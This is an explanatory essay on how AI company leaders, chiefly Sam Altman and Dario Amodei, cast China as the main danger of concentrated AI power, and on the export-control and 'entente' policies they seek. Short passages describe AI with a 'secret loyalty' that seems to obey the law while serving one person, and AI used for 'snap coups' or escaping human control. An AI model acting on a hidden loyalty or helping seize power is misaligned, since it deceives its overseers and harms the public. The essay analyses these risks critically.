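# How AI Developers Present Authoritarian Rivals as the Main Danger of Concentrated AI Power

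## What the argument is and how to test it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. Since 2024 the leaders of several of them have argued that the gravest political danger from AI is that China, or some other autocracy, will come to dominate it. They conclude that democracies, or the United States alone, must stay ahead, and they usually ask for policies such as tighter limits on chip sales to China or fewer state laws on AI. Investors and politicians say much the same. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of such talk, quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as saying that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: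 "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These claims rest on the race narrative, in which the United States and China compete to reach decisive AI first and one of them must win.

In its simplest form, the argument is that AI will give great power to whoever leads in it, autocracies would abuse that power, and therefore democracies must lead. This leaves open who inside the democracy would hold the power and who could take it away.

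People who make the argument also differ on how much power they think AI will give the leader. On a modest reading, AI resembles other strategic technologies, and the leader gets a stronger economy and a stronger army. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stronger reading, which it calls the dominance doctrine. The doctrine assumes that AI systems will at some point do most AI research themselves. Better AI would then produce better AI faster, so even a small lead would keep growing and nobody could catch up. The leader would then use its AI for weapons and industry, including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, missile defences that undo nuclear deterrence, drone swarms and automated factories. This would give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for lasting dominance over all rivals.

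The doctrine usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the step before it, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" for systems that outperform top human experts in most fields and work on their own for long periods.

On the strong reading, a lead of a few months could decide who rules the world, so a safety law that delays development by that long looks unacceptable. The same delay matters little if leads erode in the ordinary way. Rendall and colleagues cite several doubters of the strong reading. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to make any lead short-lived. The doctrine also assumes that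 the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it, and no country wins the race if they can't.

### Three places where power could concentrate

Power concentration here means that AI gives a small group power that others can no longer check. That group could be in a foreign autocracy, a democratic government, or one of the AI companies.

The familiar foreign danger is that a regime that already watches and represses its own people gets far better tools for doing so, and perhaps the means to coerce other countries. Critics of the race narrative mostly do not dispute that such regimes have a record of surveillance and repression. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants stricter rules for large technology firms, calls the Chinese government's surveillance of its citizens well documented.

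A democratic government could misuse the same tools. A would-be strongman has always needed many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. AI that does their work removes that obstacle. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system uses it to override the existing political or military chain of command. They doubt that a state, especially a democracy, would necessarily stay internally stable after winning the race.

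The companies' executives and engineers would have access to such a system before any minister or general did. Amadori and colleagues quote the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who worry about "secret loyalty", meaning AI that appears to obey the law while secretly serving one person. Foreign spies or officials might plant such a loyalty, but the researchers think the leaders of the AI projects pose the greatest risk.

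So a wide lead over China does not by itself reduce the two dangers at home. It may make them worse if a country gets its lead by steering chips, money and legal protection to a handful of firms. A defender of the argument can answer that people in a democracy can still fight back through courts, elections and the press, while the subjects of a dominant autocracy would have none of these. That answer is reasonable as long as the democratic institutions keep working. In 2026 Amodei ranked the actors who might seize power with AI, so the leaders of AI companies are well aware that there is more than one.

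### How the race narrative began, 2017 to 2022

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage". China was to catch up with the advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in theory by 2025, and be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The Council also called for the military and civilian sectors to share research, and expected AI to help maintain social stability, partly by detecting shifts in the public's psychology early.

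An American reader could find both parts of the later argument, the contest for AI power and its abuse, in that document. But much of the plan is about industrial upgrading, medical care, pensions and an ageing population, and its drafters admitted that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips.

According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

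The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, gave the narrative its official form in 2021. The commission's *Final Report* lists 15 members, including Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and the vice chair, Robert Work, wrote that the country "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". They also called this a "values competition" and described China's domestic use of AI as "a chilling precedent".

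In the same letter, Schmidt and Work worried that "only a few big companies and powerful states" would have the resources for the biggest breakthroughs, a concern often missing from later versions of the argument. To address it, they proposed spending $40 billion to expand federal AI research and open it to more people, on top of perhaps $35 billion for American chip factories.

The commission closed in October 2021, and Schmidt carried on its work in a privately funded body, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The project's first report, published on 12 September 2022, tied technology competition with China to "the contest between democracies and autocracies" (Special Competitive Studies Project, 2022). Four days later Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a change in American policy at the group's summit. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake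 Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

The policy followed three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, as export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to named countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed the measures in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Exporters needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, or anything meant for a Chinese supercomputer. Officials would by default refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories that made advanced chips (for logic chips, roughly the 16-nanometre generation and newer). Americans needed a licence even to help such a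 factory. The bureau gave military use, surveillance and human rights abuses as its reasons, and one of its officials mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, the date from the 2017 plan. At a briefing the next week, the bureau also repeated Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

All of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The frontier developers therefore did not invent the race narrative on their own, although technology executives sat on the commission that gave it official form. Its first major legal result was a limit on what American companies could sell, which counts against the view that the whole narrative is an industry trick to escape regulation.

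### Three criticisms that people run together

Critics make three different claims about the race narrative. Some say its premise about China is false. Rendall and colleagues, for instance, hold that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Some say the speaker is self-interested, because the speaker's company stands to gain. And some say that attention to a foreign rival reduces scrutiny of the companies or of one's own government. Transformer makes all three charges in a single article, and a reader could easily think that each supports the others.

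An early example of the argument came in April 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after a scandal over his company's handling of user data. He warned that American firms would "fall behind Chinese competitors" if rules held back their work in areas such as facial recognition. A photographer photographed his notes for the hearing, and the AI Now Institute quotes a line he had ready in case a senator proposed splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

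Zuckerberg's premise was partly right. China's State Council had claimed the year before that the country already led the world in visual recognition. The premise is weaker if he meant that Chinese firms face no rules. The AI Now Institute points to a growing body of Chinese data-protection law and to antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's national champions (large domestic firms that a government protects or favours because they compete with foreign rivals).

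There is little doubt about the motive, because a man who plans to bring up China when asked about breaking up his own company has an interest in that answer. But we can't judge from that interest how good Chinese facial recognition was in 2018.

Whether the warning about China affected legislation is a separate question from whether it was true or sincere. Senators could have ignored a true warning, or dropped a good bill because of a false one from someone who believed it. In 2023, the AI Now Institute found that the United States still stood out for its lack of federal privacy protections. But the country had no general privacy law before 2018 either, so the gap can't show on its own that the warning worked. We would have to know what Congress would have done if nobody had mentioned China.

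Sometimes the argument is made loudly but seems to change little. In 2021 an industry lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper opposing four antitrust bills on national security grounds. Former defence officials then made a similar case in a letter. *Politico* found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology firms. Yet in July of that year, a few months after Schmidt's commission reported, President Biden had signed an order on competition which said that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the race narrative, treats the order as a sign that the government had not fully accepted the argument.

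For this reason, quotations are weak evidence of displacement, even in large numbers. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), fear of falling behind "has become a powerful political argument against AI regulation", and the article quotes politicians from both parties as evidence. The quotations do show how far the idea has spread. But one is from Biden, whose farewell address in January 2025 called for both American leadership over China and safeguards on AI. A speech like this can't show whether the call for leadership weakened the call for safeguards.

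A proper test needs a comparison group. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used one to test a related claim, that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. Their three survey experiments had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently make them care less about present harms. In one experiment, readers of those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The difference disappeared when Hoes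 and Gilardi asked again in a larger sample.

That result does not refute the displacement charge against the race narrative, because it concerns a different narrative and measures what members of the public say after reading a few headlines. The charge is mostly about what legislators do after years of lobbying. Researchers cannot randomly assign legislators to hear the China argument, but they can compare bills that faced it with similar bills that did not, or compare the same lawmakers before and after they heard it. They can also count the bills that passed despite the argument.

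### Four questions for each case

A reader can put four questions to any text or campaign that uses the argument:

1. Whom does the author name as the danger?
2. What does the author say about the author's own company and government?
3. What does the author ask for, and who gains from it?
4. What binds the author?

A company may sincerely promise to use its power well, but the promise binds the company only if somebody outside can enforce it, through a law, a contract or an auditor with real authority, and if breaking it has consequences for the company. Answering these questions won't establish what China is doing, which requires evidence about China.

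The 2021 letter is a good first test. Schmidt and Work name China first, but they also name big companies and extremism at home. They criticise their own government mainly for being slow to adopt AI, and on possible abuse they call only for privacy standards and democratic norms. They ask for a great deal of public money, part of which would give researchers outside the big firms shared access to cloud computing. Cloud providers might well gain too, and Jassy, one of the commissioners, ran Amazon's cloud business at the time. As for what constrained the authors, the commission could only make recommendations, and seven months after it reported it no longer existed.

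## Sam Altman's 2024 op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI

On 25 July 2024, the *Washington Post* published an op-ed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, under the headline "Who will control the future of AI?" Altman gave two possible answers. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (Ma, 2024) quotes both. In one future, the United States and its allies advance a global AI that "spreads the technology's benefits and opens access to it". In the other, "nations or movements that don't share our values" use AI to strengthen and extend their power. "There is no third option," Altman wrote, and he said it was time to choose.

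Altman thought the United States was ahead but could lose its lead, because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. He cited as evidence Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and China's plan to lead by 2030, which the State Council set out in 2017.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*, Altman expected autocracies with a lead in AI to force American and other companies to share user data. He also expected them to use the technology to spy on their own citizens in new ways or to build cyberweapons to use against other countries. The spying and cyberweapons would extend what such governments already do. Forcing foreign companies to share data would take an extra step, because a government with better AI would still have to gain leverage over them, perhaps by making them depend on its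 technology.

Altman also claimed that "democratic AI" was ahead because the American political system had empowered companies, entrepreneurs and academics to innovate. Here the phrase means AI made by people in a democracy, but many readers would take it to mean AI over which voters have some say. A company in a democracy can build AI while answering mainly to its board and investors, so the success of American firms is little evidence that voters have a say over AI.

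### The four requests

Altman first asked for better security, with AI companies strengthening their cyber defences and data protection and the government helping to develop the measures. The public would benefit if foreign spies found it harder to steal powerful models, and OpenAI would get protection for its most valuable property, possibly with public help. The request comes fairly close to a duty, since the companies would have to do much of the work, but Altman proposed a partnership rather than an enforceable standard. Defences against hackers also don't prevent misuse by the people who run the company. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* quotes another complaint, from the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, that Altman worried about hackers taking training data from AI companies but not about AI companies taking it from the people who created it.

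Altman's second request was for "significantly larger quantities" of infrastructure, from data centres to power plants. He said that building it would create jobs around the country, and that partnerships between government and business could widen access to AI. OpenAI would benefit more directly, because computing power is what it most needs to train and sell its models. The request included no obligation for the company to share that computing power. Mitchell also pointed out that Altman did not mention how using so much electricity would affect the climate.

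Altman succeeded on infrastructure, at least politically. The Japan Times (2025) describes a 25-minute phone call in January 2025, days before Donald Trump's inauguration, in which Altman told Trump that the industry would achieve AGI during his presidency. The two were preparing to announce Stargate, a data-centre venture, which put OpenAI at the centre of the new administration's AI agenda. The op-ed may have had little to do with this, since Trump also liked big deals.

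Altman's third request was for a "commercial diplomacy policy", meaning clear rules on export controls and foreign investment. He wrote that some chips, training data and code might be so sensitive that they had to stay in the United States. The public would gain if the rules kept the strongest systems away from hostile governments. OpenAI would gain clarity about where it could build and sell, and would face weaker competition from abroad. But the rules would also constrain OpenAI. The Center for AI Policy's *Democratizing AI Governance* (2024) notes that Altman had recently toured the world to raise trillions of dollars, and investment rules could have stopped him from taking some of that money. The request therefore involved real legal duties, but they concern the company's dealings with foreigners and would not limit its power over Americans.

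Altman's last request was for new ways to set global norms for AI, with a focus on safety and a role for poorer countries. He offered two very different models without committing to either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites, while the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates internet addresses. A body like the IAEA could require OpenAI to admit inspectors, and the public might gain more from that than from anything else on Altman's list. One like ICANN might mostly give the company a single set of rules that it had helped to write.

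The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, replied the same day with *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and clear export controls. But he called the safety part "vaporware", meaning software that a company announces and never delivers, because Altman asked for investment now and offered only a vague international body later. That seems right about the op-ed, but it is a little unfair to Altman's conduct that summer. About a week later, he announced that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body, early access to its next major model. According to Sharma's *Sam Altman* (2024), he also said that the company had changed its policies so that current and former employees could raise concerns freely.

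Those steps were voluntary, and OpenAI could later reverse them. That year, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed binding duties, including outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto it, and he did. Tech Policy Press allows for a sympathetic explanation, that OpenAI objected mainly to a state making such rules.

Scott Bade, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to make the AI sector a national champion, and that every emerging technology sector tries this. The Decoder found Altman's worries about authoritarian control reasonable but thought his requests looked like a wish list for OpenAI's profits. Both judgements can be true. Better security and more power plants might help the country as well as the company, and export rules might help the country even at some cost to the company.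 Nothing on the list would let outsiders stop OpenAI from misusing the power it hoped to gain.

### Futures the choice leaves out

Altman's choice between democratic and authoritarian AI seems to cover every possibility because it combines the question of which countries lead in AI with the question of whether many people share the resulting power or a few hold it. He paired democratic leadership with wide access and authoritarian leadership with entrenched power, leaving out the mixed cases.

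Suppose the United States keeps its lead, and three companies own all the best models. Their executives decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Elections continue, but the winners depend on those companies for defence systems, the civil service and much of the economy, so no minister dares to oppose them. Altman's first future was supposed to prevent this by opening access, but a customer can use a model every day and still have no say in how the company trains it or whom it refuses to serve.

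A president could also use American AI to track opponents and replace officials who might refuse an illegal order. Altman warned that autocracies would force companies to hand over user data, but an elected government can demand data too, and people have to rely on courts and legislators to limit what it takes. Weeks before the op-ed, OpenAI had appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board's safety committee. Ma reports that Edward Snowden, who exposed the agency's mass surveillance, responded by telling people never to trust OpenAI.

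It is also possible that nobody dominates, either because leads in AI don't last or because rivals agree on limits. Altman's example of the IAEA suggests the second possibility. Governments founded the agency in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals. If he thought something similar could work for AI, then a deal between rivals was at least a partial third option. He may have meant a body for the American-led coalition only, but then the IAEA is an odd model.

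The most charitable explanation for these omissions is that Altman had a short newspaper article in which to persuade Washington of one point about foreign policy. He was not recommending rule by a few companies, since he described the good future as one of shared benefits, and he conceded that "identifying the right decision-making body is important". He may also have trusted democratic institutions to deal with abuses at home. He may have meant "no third option" more as a call for democracies to act before somebody else decides than as a claim about logic.

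This explains well why he gave the domestic dangers little space, but not why he gave them none. Schmidt and Work were at least as worried about China in 2021, and they still mentioned the power of a few big companies in a short letter. The omission matters more in Altman's case because his company is one of those that could gain such power. The infrastructure he requested could make a corporate concentration of power more likely, and a reader who accepts that there are only two futures has no reason to ask whether it would.

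The month after the op-ed, the Center for AI Policy sent a mobile billboard to the Democratic National Convention with the message "Sam Altman is not Uncle Sam." The group called him a symbol of unhealthy concentration of power within the industry. The billboard wasn't much of an argument, but the group was raising a possible future that Altman had left out, in which power is concentrated within the AI industry.

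### The 2017 pitch to intelligence officials

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a *New Yorker* investigation, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", that Altman cited a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017 when asking for public money. They discussed the investigation on a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). They reported that he made the claim to intelligence officials more than once, starting that year.

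Landymore, citing the *New Yorker* in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, reports that when officials asked Altman for his source, he answered, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. The official who looked into the claim called it "a sales pitch", which Landymore takes to mean that Altman had made it all up. The quote doesn't establish that, because Altman could have been exaggerating a rumour he partly believed.

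The same investigation reported that, also in 2017, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, suggested playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps through a bidding war for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would have to fund the company because refusing would be dangerous. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* reports that OpenAI calls this account of the discussions "ridiculous", while former employees stand by it. The denial does not cover what Altman told intelligence officials about China. Landymore reports no answer from Altman on that point, though Altman may have given one elsewhere.

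The story depends on people's memories of conversations almost nine years earlier, and the official who made the harshest judgement is unnamed. If the story is accurate, Altman presented an alarming claim about China as fact, could not support it, and used it to ask for billions. The plan the State Council published that July is very different from a crash programme to build AGI. Even in 2026, Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralise computing power, which it considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI effort.

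We should therefore be slow to believe Altman's claims about China when he gives no source. The op-ed is somewhat more credible than the pitch, because anyone can look up the 2030 target.

### How Altman's framing changed in 2025 and 2026

Altman at first continued to present AI as a rivalry between democracies and authoritarian states. In December 2024, after Trump's election victory, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) reported that Altman supported the incoming president in the AI race. The following year, OpenAI's filing on Trump's AI plan still contrasted democratic American AI with the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party.

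Altman was already moving in another direction in his personal writing. In "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 blog post, Altman (2025) wrote that once researchers had solved the problem of making AI do what people want, the next step was to make superintelligence cheap, widely available, and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". That phrase covers dangers the op-ed had left out, and he did not exempt American companies or the United States.

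In April 2026 he offered a new choice between two futures in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Either "a small handful of companies" would control superintelligence, or people would hold power in a decentralised way. He named no rival state. He promised to resist the concentration of power and said AI labs should not make the key decisions alone. Earlier that month, after the *New Yorker* investigation and an attack on his home, he had written that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies".

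The new choice also has gaps. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that Altman left out a field of many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still call the result decentralised. The choice also omits democratic governments that use AI against their own citizens. Altman still wanted "huge amounts of AI infrastructure", almost the same request he had made in 2024, but he now justified it by universal prosperity instead of the contest with autocracies. This suggests that the request may have come before either reason, though more computing power could serve both aims.

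Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* compares Altman's statements about democracy with OpenAI's lobbying. The company had worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act, and it backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some serious harms if it published safety reports and had not acted recklessly or intentionally. Lobbying is part of the democratic process, but a company that lobbies to limit its own liability does not become easier to control democratically.

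By July 2026 Altman was asking for something closer to outside control. In the *Financial Times* he proposed an American-led international forum that would set standards, assess risks and "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes his argument that no single country should dominate AI and that rival powers have governed dangerous technologies together before. He cited the IAEA again, this time as a precedent for cooperation between rivals. Part of the 2024 coalition remained, since the United States would lead the forum and countries would get the technology if they followed its rules. It was unclear how anyone would enforce those rules, because inspectors can't see a model's training from outside a data centre.

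OpenAI went further on 9 September, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) admitted that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and argued that public rules should reduce the concentration of power. He wanted to require testing, independent assessment and incident reports, which would give OpenAI legal duties that Altman had not asked for in 2024. Lehane still promised that strong safeguards would bring "lasting American leadership", so he kept the earlier goal but used it as a reason to regulate the companies.

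## Dario Amodei's 2024 and 2025 case for a democratic coalition

In October 2024 Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), a long essay on how AI could make the world better. Most of it deals with disease, mental health, poverty and work. In the part on peace and government, he set out a much more detailed plan than Altman's for keeping democracies ahead.

Amodei described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could arrive as early as 2026. He expected it to improve health almost by default, but he saw "no strong reason" to believe it would favour democracy or peace, because AI can help either side in a conflict. It also makes propaganda and surveillance more effective, which helps autocrats. He wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy was "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", so people who wanted it would have to fight for it.

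### How the entente strategy works

Amodei called his plan the "entente strategy", a name he took from a forthcoming paper by RAND, an American research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would then use its lead, even a temporary one, to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei called the stick.

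The carrot was a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition would offer to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

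Each part of the plan rests on an assumption that could be false. Scaling quickly helps only if the companies can still control what they build and if they work toward the coalition's goals. Amodei said the plan would need "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments", but he did not say who would decide if they disagreed.

Blocking chips works if computing power decides who leads and adversaries can neither make enough chips nor smuggle them. Military superiority requires the coalition to turn better AI into better weapons and intelligence before its rivals catch up, without frightening them into attacking first. Amodei's own essay gives reason to doubt that the coalition could do this, because he thought even a country of geniuses would have to wait for experiments and hardware, and an army needs a great deal of hardware. He also expected AI's ability to build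 better AI to matter less "than you might imagine". He therefore did not fully share the dominance doctrine, although his strategy is most likely to work if that doctrine is true.

The coalition's offer to countries that stop competing requires it to share cures without sharing weapons. In early 2025, Amodei told Jordan Schneider, host of the *ChinaTalk* podcast, that the developer would keep the model on its own computers and rent out access. A Chinese laboratory could use it to design a cancer drug, but the developer would block questions about building hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. This seems workable, but whoever runs the model could also cut off any customer at any time. A country that took the deal would have to trust an American company and the US government with its supply of new medicines, so some countries may prefer to keep competing.

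### The Wall Street Journal op-ed

On 6 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's inauguration, Amodei presented part of this plan to the incoming administration in a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*. His co-author was Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term and now chaired the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that AI would likely be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and that early leaders would gain a lot because advances in AI would "compound on one another".

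Amodei and Pottinger mostly asked for stricter export controls. Chinese firms were using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import American chips. They wanted these countries to get the chips only if they promised not to help China's AI efforts and their data centres met verifiable security standards. They also wanted the government to track exports of AI hardware and to keep the largest data centres in the United States and its closest partners. At home, they welcomed Trump's plans to build data centres faster by improving energy infrastructure and cutting regulations, and they wanted the federal government to use more AI.

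Critics of export controls said that other countries would buy Chinese chips instead. Amodei and Pottinger answered that Huawei's best chips were much worse than Nvidia's, and that no noteworthy cluster of them existed outside China. They also quoted the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, who expected the restrictions to leave China 10 to 15 years behind in high-end chip manufacturing.

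The coalition is less prominent in the op-ed than in the essay. Amodei and Pottinger wrote about democracies and autocracies, but they told Trump that success could "extend American military pre-eminence", and they offered other countries mainly access to American chips on American terms. They may have framed the argument this way to appeal to him. Anthropic would benefit from more electricity, government customers and weaker Chinese competitors, and none of the op-ed's proposals would have imposed a new duty on the company.

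### Why DeepSeek's success did not change Amodei's mind

Later that month DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1, a model that came close to the best American models on some tasks, apparently at a much lower cost. Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. Many people concluded that export controls had failed, or that chips mattered less than they had thought. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the controls were now "even more existentially important".

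His argument starts from scaling laws, the regular pattern by which AI models improve as developers spend more on training them. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If someone finds a way to get the same results for a tenth of the money, the developer with $1 million goes from 20 to 40 per cent and the developer with $10 million goes from 40 to 60, so the richer one is as far ahead as before. Developers also spend the savings on training a smarter model, because it is worth so much.

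Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold each year. DeepSeek claimed to have spent about $6 million on the training run for V3, the model underneath R1, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By Amodei's account, V3 came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older, and Sonnet was still better, so DeepSeek was roughly on the existing trend. DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, so it was not a low-budget company. The change was that a Chinese company now had engineers good enough to compete at the frontier. If China had the engineers, its main remaining constraint was chips.

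Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require far more chips, numbering in the millions, and cost at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion, so the success of the export controls would determine which of two outcomes followed.

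Amodei argued that if China got millions of chips, the world would be bipolar, with both the United States and China having powerful AI. He did not expect this to stay balanced. He thought China could direct more talent and money to military uses, and with its large industrial base it might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China did not get the chips, the world would be unipolar, at least for a while, with only the United States and its allies having powerful AI. They might then use it to build still better AI and make their lead last. In a footnote he added that the aim was to stop authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the scientific and medical benefits.

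The reasoning about costs is good, but it shows only that controls can delay China. If costs keep falling fourfold each year, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's computing power can build in two years what the leader builds now, and one with a hundredth would need a little over three. Amodei similarly told Schneider that the largest feasible lead was about two years. A lead of that length could become permanent only if the AI itself sped up research enormously, an effect he had played down in his essay three months earlier.

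Amodei also gave little support for his claim that China would pull ahead in a bipolar world. Two countries with equally good AI might deter each other, as nuclear powers do, or agree on limits. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objects that an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one "aren't really the only choices available to us". A "unipolar" world would have one leading bloc of countries, but that bloc could contain several centres of power. Amodei expected several American companies to have millions of chips each, but did not discuss what they might do with them.

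Another difficulty is that he treated very different events as evidence for the controls. In the op-ed, he and Pottinger took a Chinese chief executive's complaint about the chip embargo as a sign that the controls worked. A few weeks later, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had not been much more short of resources than American companies, yet he still thought the controls were working. Both claims can be true if the controls only start to constrain a company when it needs millions of chips. But then neither the complaint nor DeepSeek's success is strong evidence, and the test is whether China gets chips in those numbers. Phenomenal World (2025) was more doubtful about the controls and described them as at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

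Trump talked constantly about winning the AI race, but he did not keep the chip restrictions that Amodei considered the most important way to win it. Amodei wanted to ban sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that was still legal to sell to China. Trump banned it in 2025 but lifted the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against it, according to *Trump Just Handed China the Tools to Beat America in AI* (The Free Press, 2025). In January 2026, Pottinger (2026) was still telling Congress that a lack of advanced chips was the "central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States. An editorial carried by the Times Republican (2026) in July quoted Amodei's phrase "existentially important" and complained that Trump had gone in the opposite direction.

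### Tegmark's objection that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads a research group on AI safety, attacked the entente strategy within weeks of the essay. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he called a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line.

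Tegmark thought the race to AGI was suicidal because researchers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argued that training a model not to say harmful things is different from making it not want harmful things. If the West followed the entente strategy, he thought, China would almost certainly race too, and both would cut corners on safety. He expected the likely result to be an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother, whichever country built the AGI.

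Readers who discussed the essay with Tegmark identified the main disagreement as how likely humans are to lose control of AI. One suggested that Amodei might think permanent authoritarianism is much more likely than a loss of control. Another pointed out that a permanent human dictatorship requires humans to stay in control of AI, so its probability is the chance that humans keep control multiplied by the chance of such a dictatorship if they do. Two people who fear AI-powered dictators equally can therefore still disagree about racing if they disagree about the chance of losing control.

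Suppose, for illustration, that careful democracies would have a 50 per cent chance of building powerful AI first and an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of it. Their chance of doing both would be 40 per cent. If hurrying raised their chance of being first to 80 per cent and lowered their chance of keeping control to 60 per cent, their chance of both would rise to 48 per cent, and hurrying would look worthwhile. But if hurrying lowered their chance of keeping control to 40 per cent, their chance of both would be only 32 per cent. The case for the entente therefore depends heavily on how much safety the democracies give up for speed, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

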